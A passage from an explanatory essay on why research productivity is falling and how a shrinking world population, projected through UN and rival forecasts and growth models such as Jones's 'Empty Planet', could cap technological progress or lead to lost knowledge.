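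*Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) measured recombination more directly by breaking anti-allergy drugs down into functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that give a molecule its properties. Of the new drugs from 1990–2010, 79% combined known groups in a new way and only 13% introduced a new group. The share of drugs with new groups has fallen over time. In a model Teng fitted to these data, growth without recombination would fall by 80% in the short run and to zero in the long run.

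These figures cover one class of drugs, and many of the molecules never reached patients. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, those with a new functional group attracted more citations and a larger stock market response than recombinations did. So recombination may sustain the number of new products better than their value.

### The burden of knowledge

Even if good ideas are as common as ever, reaching them may take longer. Each generation starts from scratch, and as knowledge accumulates, it has more to learn before it can add anything. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who made the argument about recipes) called this the "burden of knowledge". Researchers can respond by studying for longer or specialising more narrowly, and narrow specialists have to work in teams.

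The theory therefore predicts that inventors will start later, switch fields less often and collaborate more. Benjamin Jones found all three trends among American inventors. Later research has found that teams have continued to grow and that patents combine more technologies than they used to. Nobel laureates also tend to do their prize-winning work at an older age than earlier laureates did.

Starting research later in life seriously reduces what a person can produce, but it explains only a small part of a 41-fold decline in research productivity. Someone who retires at 65 and starts at 35 instead of 25 has 30 productive years instead of 40. They lose a quarter of their career, or more if people do their best work when young. Larger teams could account for more of the decline. If an invention that once took one person now takes four, output per person falls fourfold, although some of those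 people may be doing work that their predecessors did badly or not at all.

In principle, the burden of knowledge could eventually stop progress, because a person who needed a whole lifetime to learn the existing knowledge would never add to it. Specialisation postpones that point by dividing the knowledge among more people. It stops working if some discoveries require one person to know more than anyone can learn, or if there are too few people to cover all the specialities.

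New theories can also reduce what people have to learn. By the fifteenth century, astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe needed elaborate systems of circles on circles to predict the planets' positions in the sky. After Copernicus put the Sun at the centre and Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, their successors could make better predictions without mastering the old system. Tools help similarly. A programmer doesn't need to know how to make a chip, and a biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one.

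It's hard to measure how often this happens, but the growth in team size suggests that it hasn't fully offset the accumulation of knowledge. The evidence from economics is mixed. *Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration* (Chen, Qiao and Zhang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 economists and found that the balance of junior and senior members in research teams has stayed stable. If junior economists had become much less useful because they knew too little, you might expect teams to include fewer of them.

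### Are the extra researchers less able?

The other possible causes concern researchers and the conditions they work in. Jones's equation already includes one of them, duplicated effort, as λ. Because of duplication, losing researchers reduces output less than proportionally. If λ is 3/4, halving the number of researchers cuts their output by about 41% instead of 50%. Duplication doesn't create a ceiling and might be reduced by better communication.

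Expanding research may also lower the average ability of researchers. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Over that period, the number of researchers grew sixfold and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%.

Ekerdt and Wu inferred those researchers' ability from pay, because nobody had tested it directly. In a survey of graduates, people who left research for other work earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers close to the borderline are less able than average. Earnings also became more unequal among both researchers and other graduates as more people went to college. Most of the estimated decline in average ability comes from the expansion of college education, but researchers also became a smaller share of graduates,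 which slightly raised their average ability.

Dividing research budgets by wages doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a laboratory employs ten people at $200,000 each and later replaces them with twenty people who are half as able and earn half as much. Its budget is still $2 million, and the total ability it employs hasn't changed. But dividing the budget by the average wage gives ten researchers at first and twenty later, so measured research productivity halves. Avoiding this would require dividing by the wage for a given level of ability, which can't be calculated without knowing how able the researchers are.

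Ekerdt and Wu's data would imply a β of 1.8 if all researchers had been equally able. This is lower than the 2.9 in the previous section because the period and the count of researchers are different. Allowing for falling ability makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as fast, which corresponds to a β of about 1. A constant research force that starts with growth of 1% a year would then raise technology 11-fold in a thousand years, instead of the roughly fivefold increase implied by a β of 1.8. The latest abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data up to 2021, still reports that average ability fell by half.

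Pay is a doubtful measure of research ability, as Steve Wozniak's salary showed. Inequality in pay has also grown for reasons unrelated to talent, so the method could overstate how much the spread of ability has widened. But Ekerdt and Wu (2026) also present evidence that doesn't depend on pay. In an appendix, they compare the aptitude test scores of two generations of Americans. Scientists and engineers in the younger generation scored lower, and their scores were more spread out, while other workers' scores showed no such change. After adjusting for the year of each patent, inventors who first patented in the 2010s also received about 43% fewer citations for their early patents than those who started in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the burden of knowledge could explain some of that difference.

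This kind of decline stops when research stops expanding as a share of the workforce, so Ekerdt and Wu call it transitional. Duplication depends on the number of researchers rather than their share, so it would keep getting worse as the population grew. Neither implies a limit on how much can be discovered. Reversing the fall in average ability would not by itself produce more ideas. A country that dismissed its weakest researchers would raise the average but lose whatever they would have discovered. It would gain only if it replaced them with more talented people who now work in other jobs.

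### Grants, careers and location

The *Works in Progress* essay "Scientific slowdown is not inevitable" (2022) argues that society may simply have become worse at looking for ideas. In the mid-twentieth century, much of the most important research took place in industrial laboratories. Many of those have since declined, while teaching staff at American universities grew from 80,000 in the 1930s to more than 1.5 million. Academics advance by publishing in leading journals and collecting citations, whether or not their work is useful or even true. Some studies suggest they spend nearly half their time on grant applications. High housing costs also keep people out of the cities where inventors are most productive.

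All of this could be making research less productive, and none of it implies a ceiling, because people can change the rules. But the likely effects seem too small to explain most of the decline. If scientists once spent no time on grant applications and now spend half their time on them, that explains a factor of two. If average ability has also halved, that explains another factor of two. Accounting for both would reduce the 41-fold decline since the 1930s to about tenfold, or the 14-fold decline in the amount added per researcher to between three- and fourfold. Other problems could explain some of the remaining decline, but it would take several more of this size to explain all of it.

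Academic rules also can't directly explain the chip case studies, because those researchers worked for companies such as Intel and did not need grants. Poor academic science might have given the companies less to build on, but they had a strong incentive not to waste their engineers' time, and they still needed 18 times as many engineers.

### How to tell the causes apart

National figures on growth and research spending can't distinguish between these explanations. The blog post *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the problem to a car that burns more and more fuel without accelerating any faster, either because the engine is wearing out or because the road has become steeper. Bloom and his co-authors attribute the whole discrepancy to β, but many combinations of β, λ and the effect of technology on output would fit the same data.

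Comparing equally able researchers from different decades would help explain the decline in research productivity. If today's best chip designers achieve as much in a year as the best of the 1970s did, the cause is weaker recruits. If they achieve much less, there must be another cause. Test scores would be a better measure of ability than pay because they don't depend on what employers value.

New fields can help distinguish between these explanations because they have plenty of easy ideas and little to learn, but their researchers apply to the same funding bodies as everyone else. If the main problem is a scarcity of easy ideas or the burden of knowledge, research productivity should start high and fall as a field matures, but if it is the funding system, new fields should do badly too. Productivity in cancer research rose and later fell, which fits the first pattern better, although this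 is only one field and the early rise also needs explaining.

The burden of knowledge and bad career rules could each explain why researchers are getting older, and looking at newcomers can help to distinguish the two. According to Works in Progress, when an eminent life scientist dies unexpectedly, their collaborators publish less in the field, and outsiders enter it and produce work that is disproportionately likely to be influential. Outsiders would struggle to do this if they lacked the necessary knowledge, so established researchers seem to have been keeping some good ideas out, at least in the life sciences.

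With a thick Pareto tail, β stays constant as technology improves, but it rises with independent draws from a thin exponential tail, or as technology approaches a limit. If β rises, a constant research force would make less progress than the figures in the previous section suggest. The rise in American TFP since the 1930s is too small to show whether β is constant, so telling a thick tail from a thin one requires a much longer record.

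## How far world population may fall

In the growth models, the number of researchers must keep rising to make up for ideas getting harder to find, whatever the cause. Without AI researchers, they must all come from the human population. Demographers can predict its size over the next few decades fairly well, because most of the people who will be alive then have already been born. Its size in 2300 is far less certain, because it depends mainly on how many children women have on average, and small differences in that average compound over generations.

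### How demographers project a population

Demographers start with the number of men and women of each age. For each year of the projection, they make everyone a year older, subtract the deaths they expect at each age, adjust for migration and add births. They calculate births by multiplying the number of women of each age by the birth rate at that age. Migration doesn't change the world total, so a world projection depends only on assumptions about births and deaths.

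The usual summary of birth rates is the *total fertility rate*, the number of children a woman would have if she lived her whole reproductive life under a single year's birth rates. The Center for Retirement Research explains that the 2025 rate for the United States adds up the average number of children that women aged 15, 16, and so on up to 44 would have that year. Replacement fertility is about 2.1 births per woman in rich countries. It is slightly above two because some children die before they can become parents and slightly more boys are born than girls.

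A population can keep growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement. Imagine a country with 300 people under 30, 200 aged 30 to 59 and 100 aged 60 to 89, where everyone dies at 90. Over the next thirty years, the 300 young people have their children and the 100 oldest people die. At replacement fertility there are 300 births, so the population grows from 600 to 800. At 1.5 births per woman there are only 214 births, but that still exceeds the 100 deaths.

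| Total population | Today | After 30 years | After 60 years | After 90 years | After 120 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 births per woman | 600 | 800 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 1.5 births per woman | 600 | 714 | 667 | 477 | 340 |

Demographers call this effect *momentum*. It lasts until the large generations have grown old and died. After that, constant low fertility shrinks the population by the same fraction every generation:

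size after n generations = starting size × (fertility ÷ replacement fertility)^n

Replacement fertility is about 2.1 births per woman, so at 1.5 births each generation is 29% smaller than the one before. If every child survived and half were girls, replacement fertility would be exactly 2 and each generation would be 25% smaller. With about thirty years between generations, both figures give a decline of about 1% a year, the rate in the first section's example of a shrinking world. The population would halve every 60 to 70 years and fall by about 95% in three centuries.

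### The UN's forecast and its rivals

The best-known projections come from the United Nations. In a press release, *UN projects world population to peak within this century* (2024), the UN projected growth from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The full set of projections, *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from the UN's estimate of around 30% a decade earlier.

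The UN has revised its forecast downwards several times. In 2019 it expected the population to be 10.9 billion in 2100 and still rising. According to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), the UN's 2022 forecast was the first to project a peak this century, at 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 forecast moved the peak to 2084. The UN normally publishes a new forecast every two years, but in late October 2026 the UN Population Division still listed the 2024 one as its latest.

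Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) argue in *Terra Incognita* that UN estimates still lag well behind the decline in births, and that world fertility has probably already fallen below replacement. A news report on the paper, *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, gives their estimate of world fertility in 2026 as at most 2.19 births per woman, compared with the UN's 2.23. They put world replacement fertility at about 2.2 instead of 2.1, because more children die in poor countries and some countries have an unusually high share of boys among births. If current trends continue, they expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

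Part of Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's evidence is recent birth counts. In 37 countries, people had about 1.65 million fewer babies than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3% (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). The UN had therefore expected about 18 million births there, a small part of the world total, so the comparison doesn't show that its projections are as far off elsewhere. They also suspect that official figures overstate births in parts of Africa, where records are often poor.

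When world fertility falls below replacement is the less important part of the disagreement, though it got most of the attention. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) notes that the UN projects world fertility will drop below 2.1 around 2050. Much of the gap between that date and 2026 comes from the choice of threshold. If the UN's figure falls in a straight line from 2.23 today to 2.1 in 2050, it passes 2.2 in the early 2030s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick themselves warn against insisting on an exact year, because errors in the data could be larger than the few hundredths of a birth at stake.

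The two forecasts start only 0.04 births per woman apart, so the gap of almost thirty years between their peaks must come mostly from what they assume about later decades. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a statistical model to 236 countries and territories, separating the trend they all share from each one's own trend. The shared trend peaked in 1978. 219 of the individual trends point downwards, and none is levelling off, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Some of the steepest recent falls were in middle-income countries such as Thailand and Colombia, where fertility was 0.87 and 1.01 in 2025.

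African women now have about four children on average, and the UN projects fewer than three by 2050 and close to two by the end of the century. PRB's *Beyond the Headlines* reports that national averages range from 1.2 in Mauritius to 6.0 in Chad. If fertility in the high-fertility countries falls as fast as it did in Thailand and Colombia, the world's population will probably peak much earlier than the UN projects.

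Two other research groups publish widely used forecasts. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, predicts fertility from women's education, access to contraception, child mortality and population density. In *World population likely to shrink after mid-century*, IHME forecast that 183 of 195 countries would have fertility below replacement level by 2100. The Wittgenstein Centre, which includes researchers from the Austrian institute IIASA, asks panels of experts to estimate long-run fertility and makes separate projections for people with different levels of education.

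Pielke's *Birth Dearth or Baby Boom?* compares the population figures from these two groups. The fertility figures in the table come from *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026).

| Forecast | Peak | Population in 2100 | Births per woman around 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 2024 | 10.3 billion in 2084 | 10.2 billion | 1.8 |
| Wittgenstein Centre and IIASA, middle scenario | 10.1 billion in 2080 | 9.9 billion | 1.7 |
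| IHME, 2020 | 9.7 billion in 2064 | 8.8 billion | 1.6 (2024 update) |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | about 9 billion in 2056 | – | – |

In all four forecasts, population peaks this century, and in the first three, fertility is well below replacement at the century's end. Because each forecast is so uncertain, the gaps between their figures for 2100 matter less than their size may suggest. IHME's range for that year is 6.8 to 11.8 billion, which easily includes the UN's central figure.

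### After 2100

Few projections go past 2100, and those that stop there miss most of the decline. In November 2026 the demographer Samir KC published projections to 2300, which he and a colleague describe in IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026). The projections extend a set of scenarios that climate researchers use. In the central scenario, population peaks around 2080 and falls by only 2.4% by 2100, then by another 58% over the next two centuries, to about 4.2 billion.

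Across the four scenarios that KC extended, the population in 2300 ranges from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. The highest figure is 16 times the lowest, compared with 1.6 times in 2100. The long-run fertility rate explains most of this spread. KC used 1.75 in the central scenario and also tried 1.5 and 2.0. By the formula above, a constant rate of 2.0 would leave 72% of the original population after 200 years, 1.75 would leave 30%, and 1.5 would leave 11%. In KC's central scenario, the population falls less than the formula implies, presumably because countries take time to reach the long-run rate and population momentum delays the decline.

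Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, economists at the University of Texas at Austin, call the rise and fall of the human population "the Spike". In *After the Spike*, a Literary Hub extract from their 2025 book, they calculate that the population could fall from a peak of 10 billion to fewer than 2 billion within three hundred years if the whole world came to have birth rates that are already common in many countries. The calculation is not a forecast that such rates will last.

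An earlier paper, *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023), also modelled a recovery in fertility. The timing of the recovery matters a great deal, because a return to exactly 2.1 births per woman would stop the decline but not reverse it. If fertility stayed at 1.5 births per woman until then, each century of delay would leave the world with about a third as many people.

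### Does low fertility recover?

Recovery is built into the UN's model. Once a country has completed its fall from high to low fertility, the model draws it towards a long-term level of its own:

next year's fertility = long-term level + ρ × (this year's fertility − long-term level) + random change

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the gap remains after a year. Suppose a country has 1.2 births per woman, its long-term level is 1.6 and ρ is 0.97 (all invented numbers). Apart from random changes, fertility would take about 23 years to close half the gap and reach 1.4. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the long-term level, and there is little historical evidence for what that level should be. Demographers first estimated this part of the model from 21 countries where fertility had risen again, 19 of them in Europe.

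Most of those recoveries didn't last. Ciganda and colleagues found 55 countries and territories where fertility had dropped below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 births per woman from its lowest point, but 32 of the 40 have since fallen back below 1.5.

Some of the earlier rise also came from the timing of births. If women who would have had a second child at 27 wait until 34, the total fertility rate falls while they wait and rises again when they give birth, even though each woman has two children either way. Demographers avoid this problem by using *cohort fertility*, the average number of children women born in a particular year have over their lives, but they can't measure it until those women are in their forties.

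*The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) bases its case on cohort fertility. Its exact claim, as given in Sex, Drugs and Economics' blog post about the paper, *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), is that in the 24 countries in the Human Fertility Database where cohort fertility has fallen below 1.9, no later cohort has returned to 2.1. People often repeat this more broadly as "no country has ever recovered".

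The threshold of 1.9 matters because the United States recovered from a shallower dip. American women born in 1958 had 1.99 children on average, and those born in 1978 had 2.20. Between the same cohorts, fertility fell in 17 of the 18 other countries with data and rose very slightly in Denmark. So fertility can rise back above replacement, but nobody has seen it do so from a very low level.

The 24 cases include only women who have finished having children, so even the most recent cohorts were mostly born in the 1970s. Many of the countries are also rich and culturally similar, and probably went through the same changes at about the same time. The record is good evidence that fertility doesn't recover by itself within a generation or so, but much weaker evidence about what people might do after a century of shrinking populations, when housing, work and attitudes to family could all be very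 different.

Governments have tried to raise fertility, with little lasting success. Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost impossible to get, which briefly raised the total fertility rate but did not change the number of children women had over their lives. Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year. Its fertility rate still fell from 1.24 a decade ago to 0.87 in 2025, according to Aris. Much more generous incentives might work better, but no country has yet shown this.

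Weil (2023), in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, found that an earlier sign that fertility rises again once countries become rich enough had disappeared from the data by 2019. Geruso and Spears (2025), in *Childless or Child-fewer?*, found that in many populations fertility is below replacement even among women who have at least one child, so helping childless people who want children wouldn't be enough to raise it to replacement.

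Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect that the cause is modern life itself, which makes it expensive to have a third child and easy to have none. They reach this explanation partly by ruling out others and call it a conjecture. They also argue that because children come in whole numbers, it takes very little to move a generation from 1.8 births per woman to 1.3. That seems too strong, since the drop would require, for example, half of all women to have one child fewer. Their claim that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back towards 2.1 is more convincing. An employer who can't find workers raises wages until people apply, but no comparable mechanism makes couples have more children when the population is shrinking.

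Their long-run expectations are correspondingly low. *New Paper* (Sawyer, 2026) reproduces their concluding remarks, in which they guess that fertility will stay near 1 birth per woman in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps near 1.5 in Northern Europe. They think only very religious societies are likely to sustain 1.8. They answer "We do not know" to the question of whether fertility will recover.

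Ciganda and colleagues tested the UN's approach by training a small neural network on the fertility histories of 230 countries and territories, without assuming that fertility recovers. They made forecasts as if from 1995, 2000 and 2006, using only earlier data, and checked them against the next fifteen years. Overall, the network was about as accurate as the UN's model. But in places that started below 1.5 births per woman, on average the UN's model predicted 0.08 births per woman too many, while the network's error was close to zero.

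The network now predicts that low fertility will spread to more countries without falling much further. It predicts that 58 of 130 countries and territories will be below 1.5 births per woman in 2038, compared with 42 in the UN's projection and 57 in IHME's. But it predicts that only 12 will be below 1.3, about the same as the UN and half as many as IHME.

The test also gives a reason to doubt the lowest population forecasts. In countries at or above replacement, both the network and the UN's model predicted about 0.1 births per woman too few, because fertility fell more slowly than predicted, at least up to 2021. So the UN may overestimate how much fertility will recover in countries like Japan, but forecasts that African fertility will fall as quickly as Thailand's did could easily be too low.

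### Could high-fertility groups reverse the decline?

Even if average fertility stays low for generations, some groups have more children than others. If their children also have large families, these groups will make up a growing share of the population and could eventually raise the average above replacement. Jason Collins and Lionel Page made this argument in 2019 with a model in which fertility is heritable, and Eric Kaufmann made a version about religious groups in the 2010 book *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?*

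Suppose 1% of people belong to a group in which each generation is 50% larger than the last, while among everyone else each generation is 30% smaller than the last, and nobody changes groups.

| Size of each generation (first = 100) | Now | After 90 years | After 180 years | After 270 years | After 360 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-fertility group | 1 | 3 | 11 | 38 | 130 |
| Everyone else | 99 | 34 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
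| Total | 100 | 37 | 23 | 42 | 131 |

The total falls by more than three-quarters, then recovers completely. None of the projections to 2300 can show this, because KC's scenarios assume that countries and educational groups converge on a common fertility level.

The weak point of the argument is the assumption that nobody leaves. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show what happens without it. Write F for the number of daughters per woman in the high-fertility group, and p for the share of those daughters who go on to have high fertility themselves. If nobody joins from outside, the group grows only if

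p × F > 1

F is 1.5 in the table, so the group would shrink along with everyone else if fewer than two-thirds of its daughters kept up its high fertility. The population can therefore decline even if children resemble their parents quite closely.

Arenberg and colleagues also give an example in which daughters can switch from high to low fertility or the reverse. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, and 80% of those daughters also have high fertility. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, and 25% of those daughters switch to high fertility. In the long run, this population shrinks by only about 1.3% per *generation*. If high-fertility women had 1.25 daughters each instead of 1.2, it would grow. The example proves that inherited fertility doesn't guarantee population growth, but it also shows that a small rise in fertility might be enough to produce it.

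Families seem to pass on fertility only weakly. Arenberg and colleagues cite work by Tom Vogl, who found a positive but low correlation between the fertility of parents and children in countries where fertility has already fallen. He also found that this correlation had only a small effect on average fertility in the past. Membership of high-fertility groups isn't very stable either. The share of Americans who described themselves as religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

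Fertility is also falling within the groups that have the most children. Using surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births, Arenberg and colleagues found that the number of children women had by age 30 had fallen over time in all but two countries. In India it had fallen in all 16 groups they defined by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. In the United States, religious women still have more children than other women, but completed fertility fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. If fertility in the largest families eventually drops below replacement as well, p × F will be below 1 even if every daughter follows her mother.

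These surveys use very broad categories, though, and the argument requires only one small group whose members have very high fertility and rarely leave. If the women in this group had three daughters each, it would grow as long as more than a third of the daughters had equally large families. National surveys could easily miss such a group while it was still small. But even the group in the table, which starts with 1% of the population and never loses a member, takes almost two centuries to stop the decline.

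## What happens to knowledge when the population shrinks

Demographers can't say whether or when a falling population would level off. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones takes the simplest case, in which the population falls by the same percentage every year forever, and works out how far technology would still advance. This case shows how a declining population differs from a merely small one, though Jones notes that it isn't a forecast.

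### A limited amount of research left

In the first section's example, a population that shrank by 1% a year could add at most 100 more units of technology, however long it lasted. Research effort is limited in the same way. If the research force and the population both shrink at a rate η per year, all future research effort adds up to 1/η years at today's level, or 100 years when η is 1%.

In Romer's model, growth is proportional to the number of researchers, so a growth rate that starts at g₀ falls in step with the population. All future growth adds up to g₀/η, and technology (today = 1) approaches a ceiling of

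A* = e^(g₀/η)

If knowledge initially grows by 1% a year and the population falls by 1% a year, the exponent is 1 and the ceiling on knowledge is e, or about 2.7, times its starting level.

In Jones's model, past progress also slows growth (β), while duplicated work means that research output falls more slowly than the number of researchers (λ):

dA/dt = g₀ × e^(−ληt) × A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by A^(1−β) and adding up over all future years gives

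(A*^β − 1)/β = g₀/(λη)

and therefore

A* = (1 + βg₀/(λη))^(1/β)

If β is 3, λ is 1 and both rates are 1%, this is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. Jones measures technology in units that raise income one for one, so the same figures apply to income per person.

| Long-run income per person (today = 1, growth starts at 1% a year) | Population falls 0.5% a year | Population falls 1% a year | Population falls 2% a year |
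|---|---|---|---|
| Romer's model | 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Jones's model, β = 2 and λ = 3/4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Jones's model, β = 3 and λ = 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

When λ is 1, technology depends only on how much research people have done in total, not on when they did it. A population that shrinks by 1% a year forever therefore ends up with the technology it would have reached in one century at constant size.

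Even if the population fell by only 0.1% a year, so that people still did as much research in total as 1,000 years at today's rate, technology could reach at most 3.1 times today's level with β at 3. In the first section's made-up example, full technological potential was ten times today's level. Reaching it would take about 33,000 years of research at today's rate, so the population could shrink by no more than 0.003% a year.

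Most of the remaining progress would come early. If the population shrinks by 1% a year, technology gets halfway to its ceiling in about 49 years if β is 3, 73 years if β is 2 and λ is 3/4, and 97 years in Romer's model. Jones gives 85 to 133 years for the first two cases and about 250 for Romer's, but his formula produces those figures for a decline of 0.5%. After 49 years the population would still be about three-fifths of its present size, so progress would slow dramatically long before the population became small.

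With a constant population, Romer's equation multiplies technology by 22,000 over a thousand years, and Jones's by about 3. With a shrinking population, both models have a ceiling on technology and differ only in how high it is. Technology would avoid a ceiling in the 1% example only if β were −1 or lower, meaning that each doubling of technology at least doubled the growth rate that a given number of researchers could achieve. Estimates of β for the whole economy are 2 or 3.

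### Living off inherited wealth

In a few economists' models, income keeps rising in a shrinking population, despite fewer new ideas, because people inherit machines, buildings and land from a much larger population. Jones objects that one of these models assumes that capital never wears out. In reality, capital wears out by perhaps 3–5% a year, while populations shrink by 1% or less. People would have to keep replacing their machines, and capital per person would level off.

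Land doesn't wear out in the same way, but having more of it per person raises income only up to a point. Jones doubts that a Robinson Crusoe with the whole Earth to himself would have an extremely high income.

### Would innovation stop?

*Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, makes a similar argument based on economic activity instead of population. People try the easiest innovations first, which slows growth, but a richer world has more means of finding new ones. Since growth has been roughly exponential for long periods, Hanson infers that these two effects roughly balance. If the economy shrank to 30% of its peak, people would make at most 30% as many typical innovations a year as at the peak. Hanson concludes that innovation "grinds to a halt".

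A reader objected that this doesn't follow, because less innovation is not the same as none. The objection is right for any particular year. Hanson later explained the claim by assuming that total innovation is proportional to all economic activity to date.

Suppose an economy has grown by 3% a year until now. Its total past activter then equals about 33 years of today's output, so this year adds 3% to the total. If the economy now starts shrinking by 1% a year, it will add only about 0.4% a year to the total in a hundred years, and 0.04% in three hundred. Activity would never stop, but all future activity would add up to only 100 years of today's output. Under Hanson's assumption, total innovation would roughly quadruple and then level off. "Halt" is therefore a fair description of the long-run percentage growth rate, but it is misleading about future innovation, which would total about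 three times all innovation so far.

An economy also shrinks more slowly than its population if people are getting richer. When income per person grows by 1% and the population falls by 1%, total output stays the same. In Hanson's version of the argument, innovation could therefore take longer to slow.

Hanson adds reasons things could be worse. Firms would have fewer customers to spread fixed costs over, so they might abandon methods that are profitable only at large scale. If growth ever resumed, innovation would not return to its old rate until the economy regained its old size, and by then people might have lost the habit of innovating. These effects are plausible, but Hanson doesn't estimate how large they would be.

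### The fertility trap

A government could try to escape the ceiling by encouraging people to have more children, but Jones finds that this might stop being worthwhile if the government waited too long.

In the model, people divide their time between work and raising children. They have children because they like having them, and ignore the chance that those children will have ideas that benefit everyone else. Jones sets the model's parameters so that the population shrinks by 0.5% a year when people decide for themselves how many children to have. A hypothetical planner who also counted the value of the ideas would want more births.

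If the planner takes over while technology is still growing at 1% a year, under the best policy the population eventually grows by 1.16% a year and income per person by 0.43%. People would spend 46% of their time raising and educating children, compared with an eighth under the original arrangement. Jones suggests a society might bring about this drastic change with a policy such as a fertility subsidy.

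If the planner takes over later, technology is more advanced and there are fewer people to improve it. An extra person's ideas then raise income by a smaller percentage, so the planner is less willing to give up other things for more births. With β at 2 and λ at 3/4, the turning point comes when technological growth has fallen to about 0.1% a year. If growth starts at 1%, that takes about 240 years, during which the population falls by about 70%.

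To keep growth from slowing any further at that point, the population would have to grow by roughly 0.26% a year. A planner who arrives after the turning point chooses slower population growth than that. Growth then slows again, which makes new ideas worth even less, so the planner chooses even fewer births. Once growth falls to about 0.06%, the planner lets the population shrink, which leads to the Empty Planet outcome the policy was supposed to prevent. Income rises by only another 31% from then on.

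The trap comes from what the planner values. Under the equations for population and technology, exponential growth would eventually return if people had enough children to make the population grow steadily again, however late they started. The planner doesn't choose this because the extra children seem to be worth less than what people would have to give up to raise them.

Three assumptions produce this result. The first is that, like the parents, the planner doesn't value descendants enough for their own sake to keep the population from shrinking. The second is that ideas matter enough for early action to be worthwhile. If they mattered much less, the Empty Planet would be the best outcome from the start. The third is that the planner discounts the future by 1.1% a year. Under Jones's equations, a planner who discounted it by 0.95%, all else equal, would always want a growing population,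 so could never fall into the trap.

Samuel Kortum, whose search model appeared earlier, notes in a discussion of Jones's paper that the planner at the turning point is indifferent between a future with a growing population and endless progress and one with neither. He suggests that anyone who finds this absurd should change the planner's preferences. The alternative is to accept the planner's judgement and reconsider whether slow growth is so bad. Either way, the trap is a poor reason to think that a society that wanted to recover would be unable to.

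### Forgetting

All these ceilings assume that people never lose knowledge. Jones notes that some civilisations lost fundamental ideas as they declined, and that if knowledge were lost at a constant rate, living standards in a world with a shrinking population would eventually fall instead of levelling off.

Even very slow losses of knowledge would eventually make technology decline. Suppose the population shrinks by 1% a year, technology initially grows by 1% a year, β is 3, and people forget 0.1% of their technology every year (an invented rate). Technology then peaks at about a third above today's level after some 140 years. After about 550 years, it is back to today's level and still falling.

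Researchers most often cite the case of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items when Europeans arrived. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

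Some of the difference seems to come from losses. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Tasmanians may have used some of them to make warm clothing, which they also appear to have lost despite the cool climate.

Henrich explains this with a model in which everybody tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the next generation's example. The average skill changes each generation by

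s × (ln N + 0.58) − c

where N is the number of learners, s is how much their results vary, and c is how far the most common result falls short of the original. Harder skills have a larger c. If c is five times s, a population needs only about 80 learners to keep the skill from declining, but if c is ten times s, it needs more than 12,000. A population that suddenly becomes small and isolated can therefore keep its simple skills, and even improve them, while it loses the complex ones.

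Researchers dispute both the facts and the explanation. Henrich also reports that Tasmanians gave up fishing about 3,800 years ago, but acknowledges a rival theory that they had never fished and that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals they butchered. Henrich's argument doesn't depend on whether they fished. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) tested the model under more cautious assumptions and found that it largely held up. But Vaesen and three co-authors (2016) later argued that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity, in Tasmania or elsewhere.

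Comparisons between other societies give mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Mark Collard and colleagues' study of 40 farming and herding groups, found that larger populations had more varied toolkits. But a later review by Collard and others, quoted in *Expanding the causal menu*, found that over two-thirds of the tests done by then had failed to support the population-size theory. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted complex tools better than population size did. Critics have also pointed to small populations that maintain highly complex technology, according to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*.

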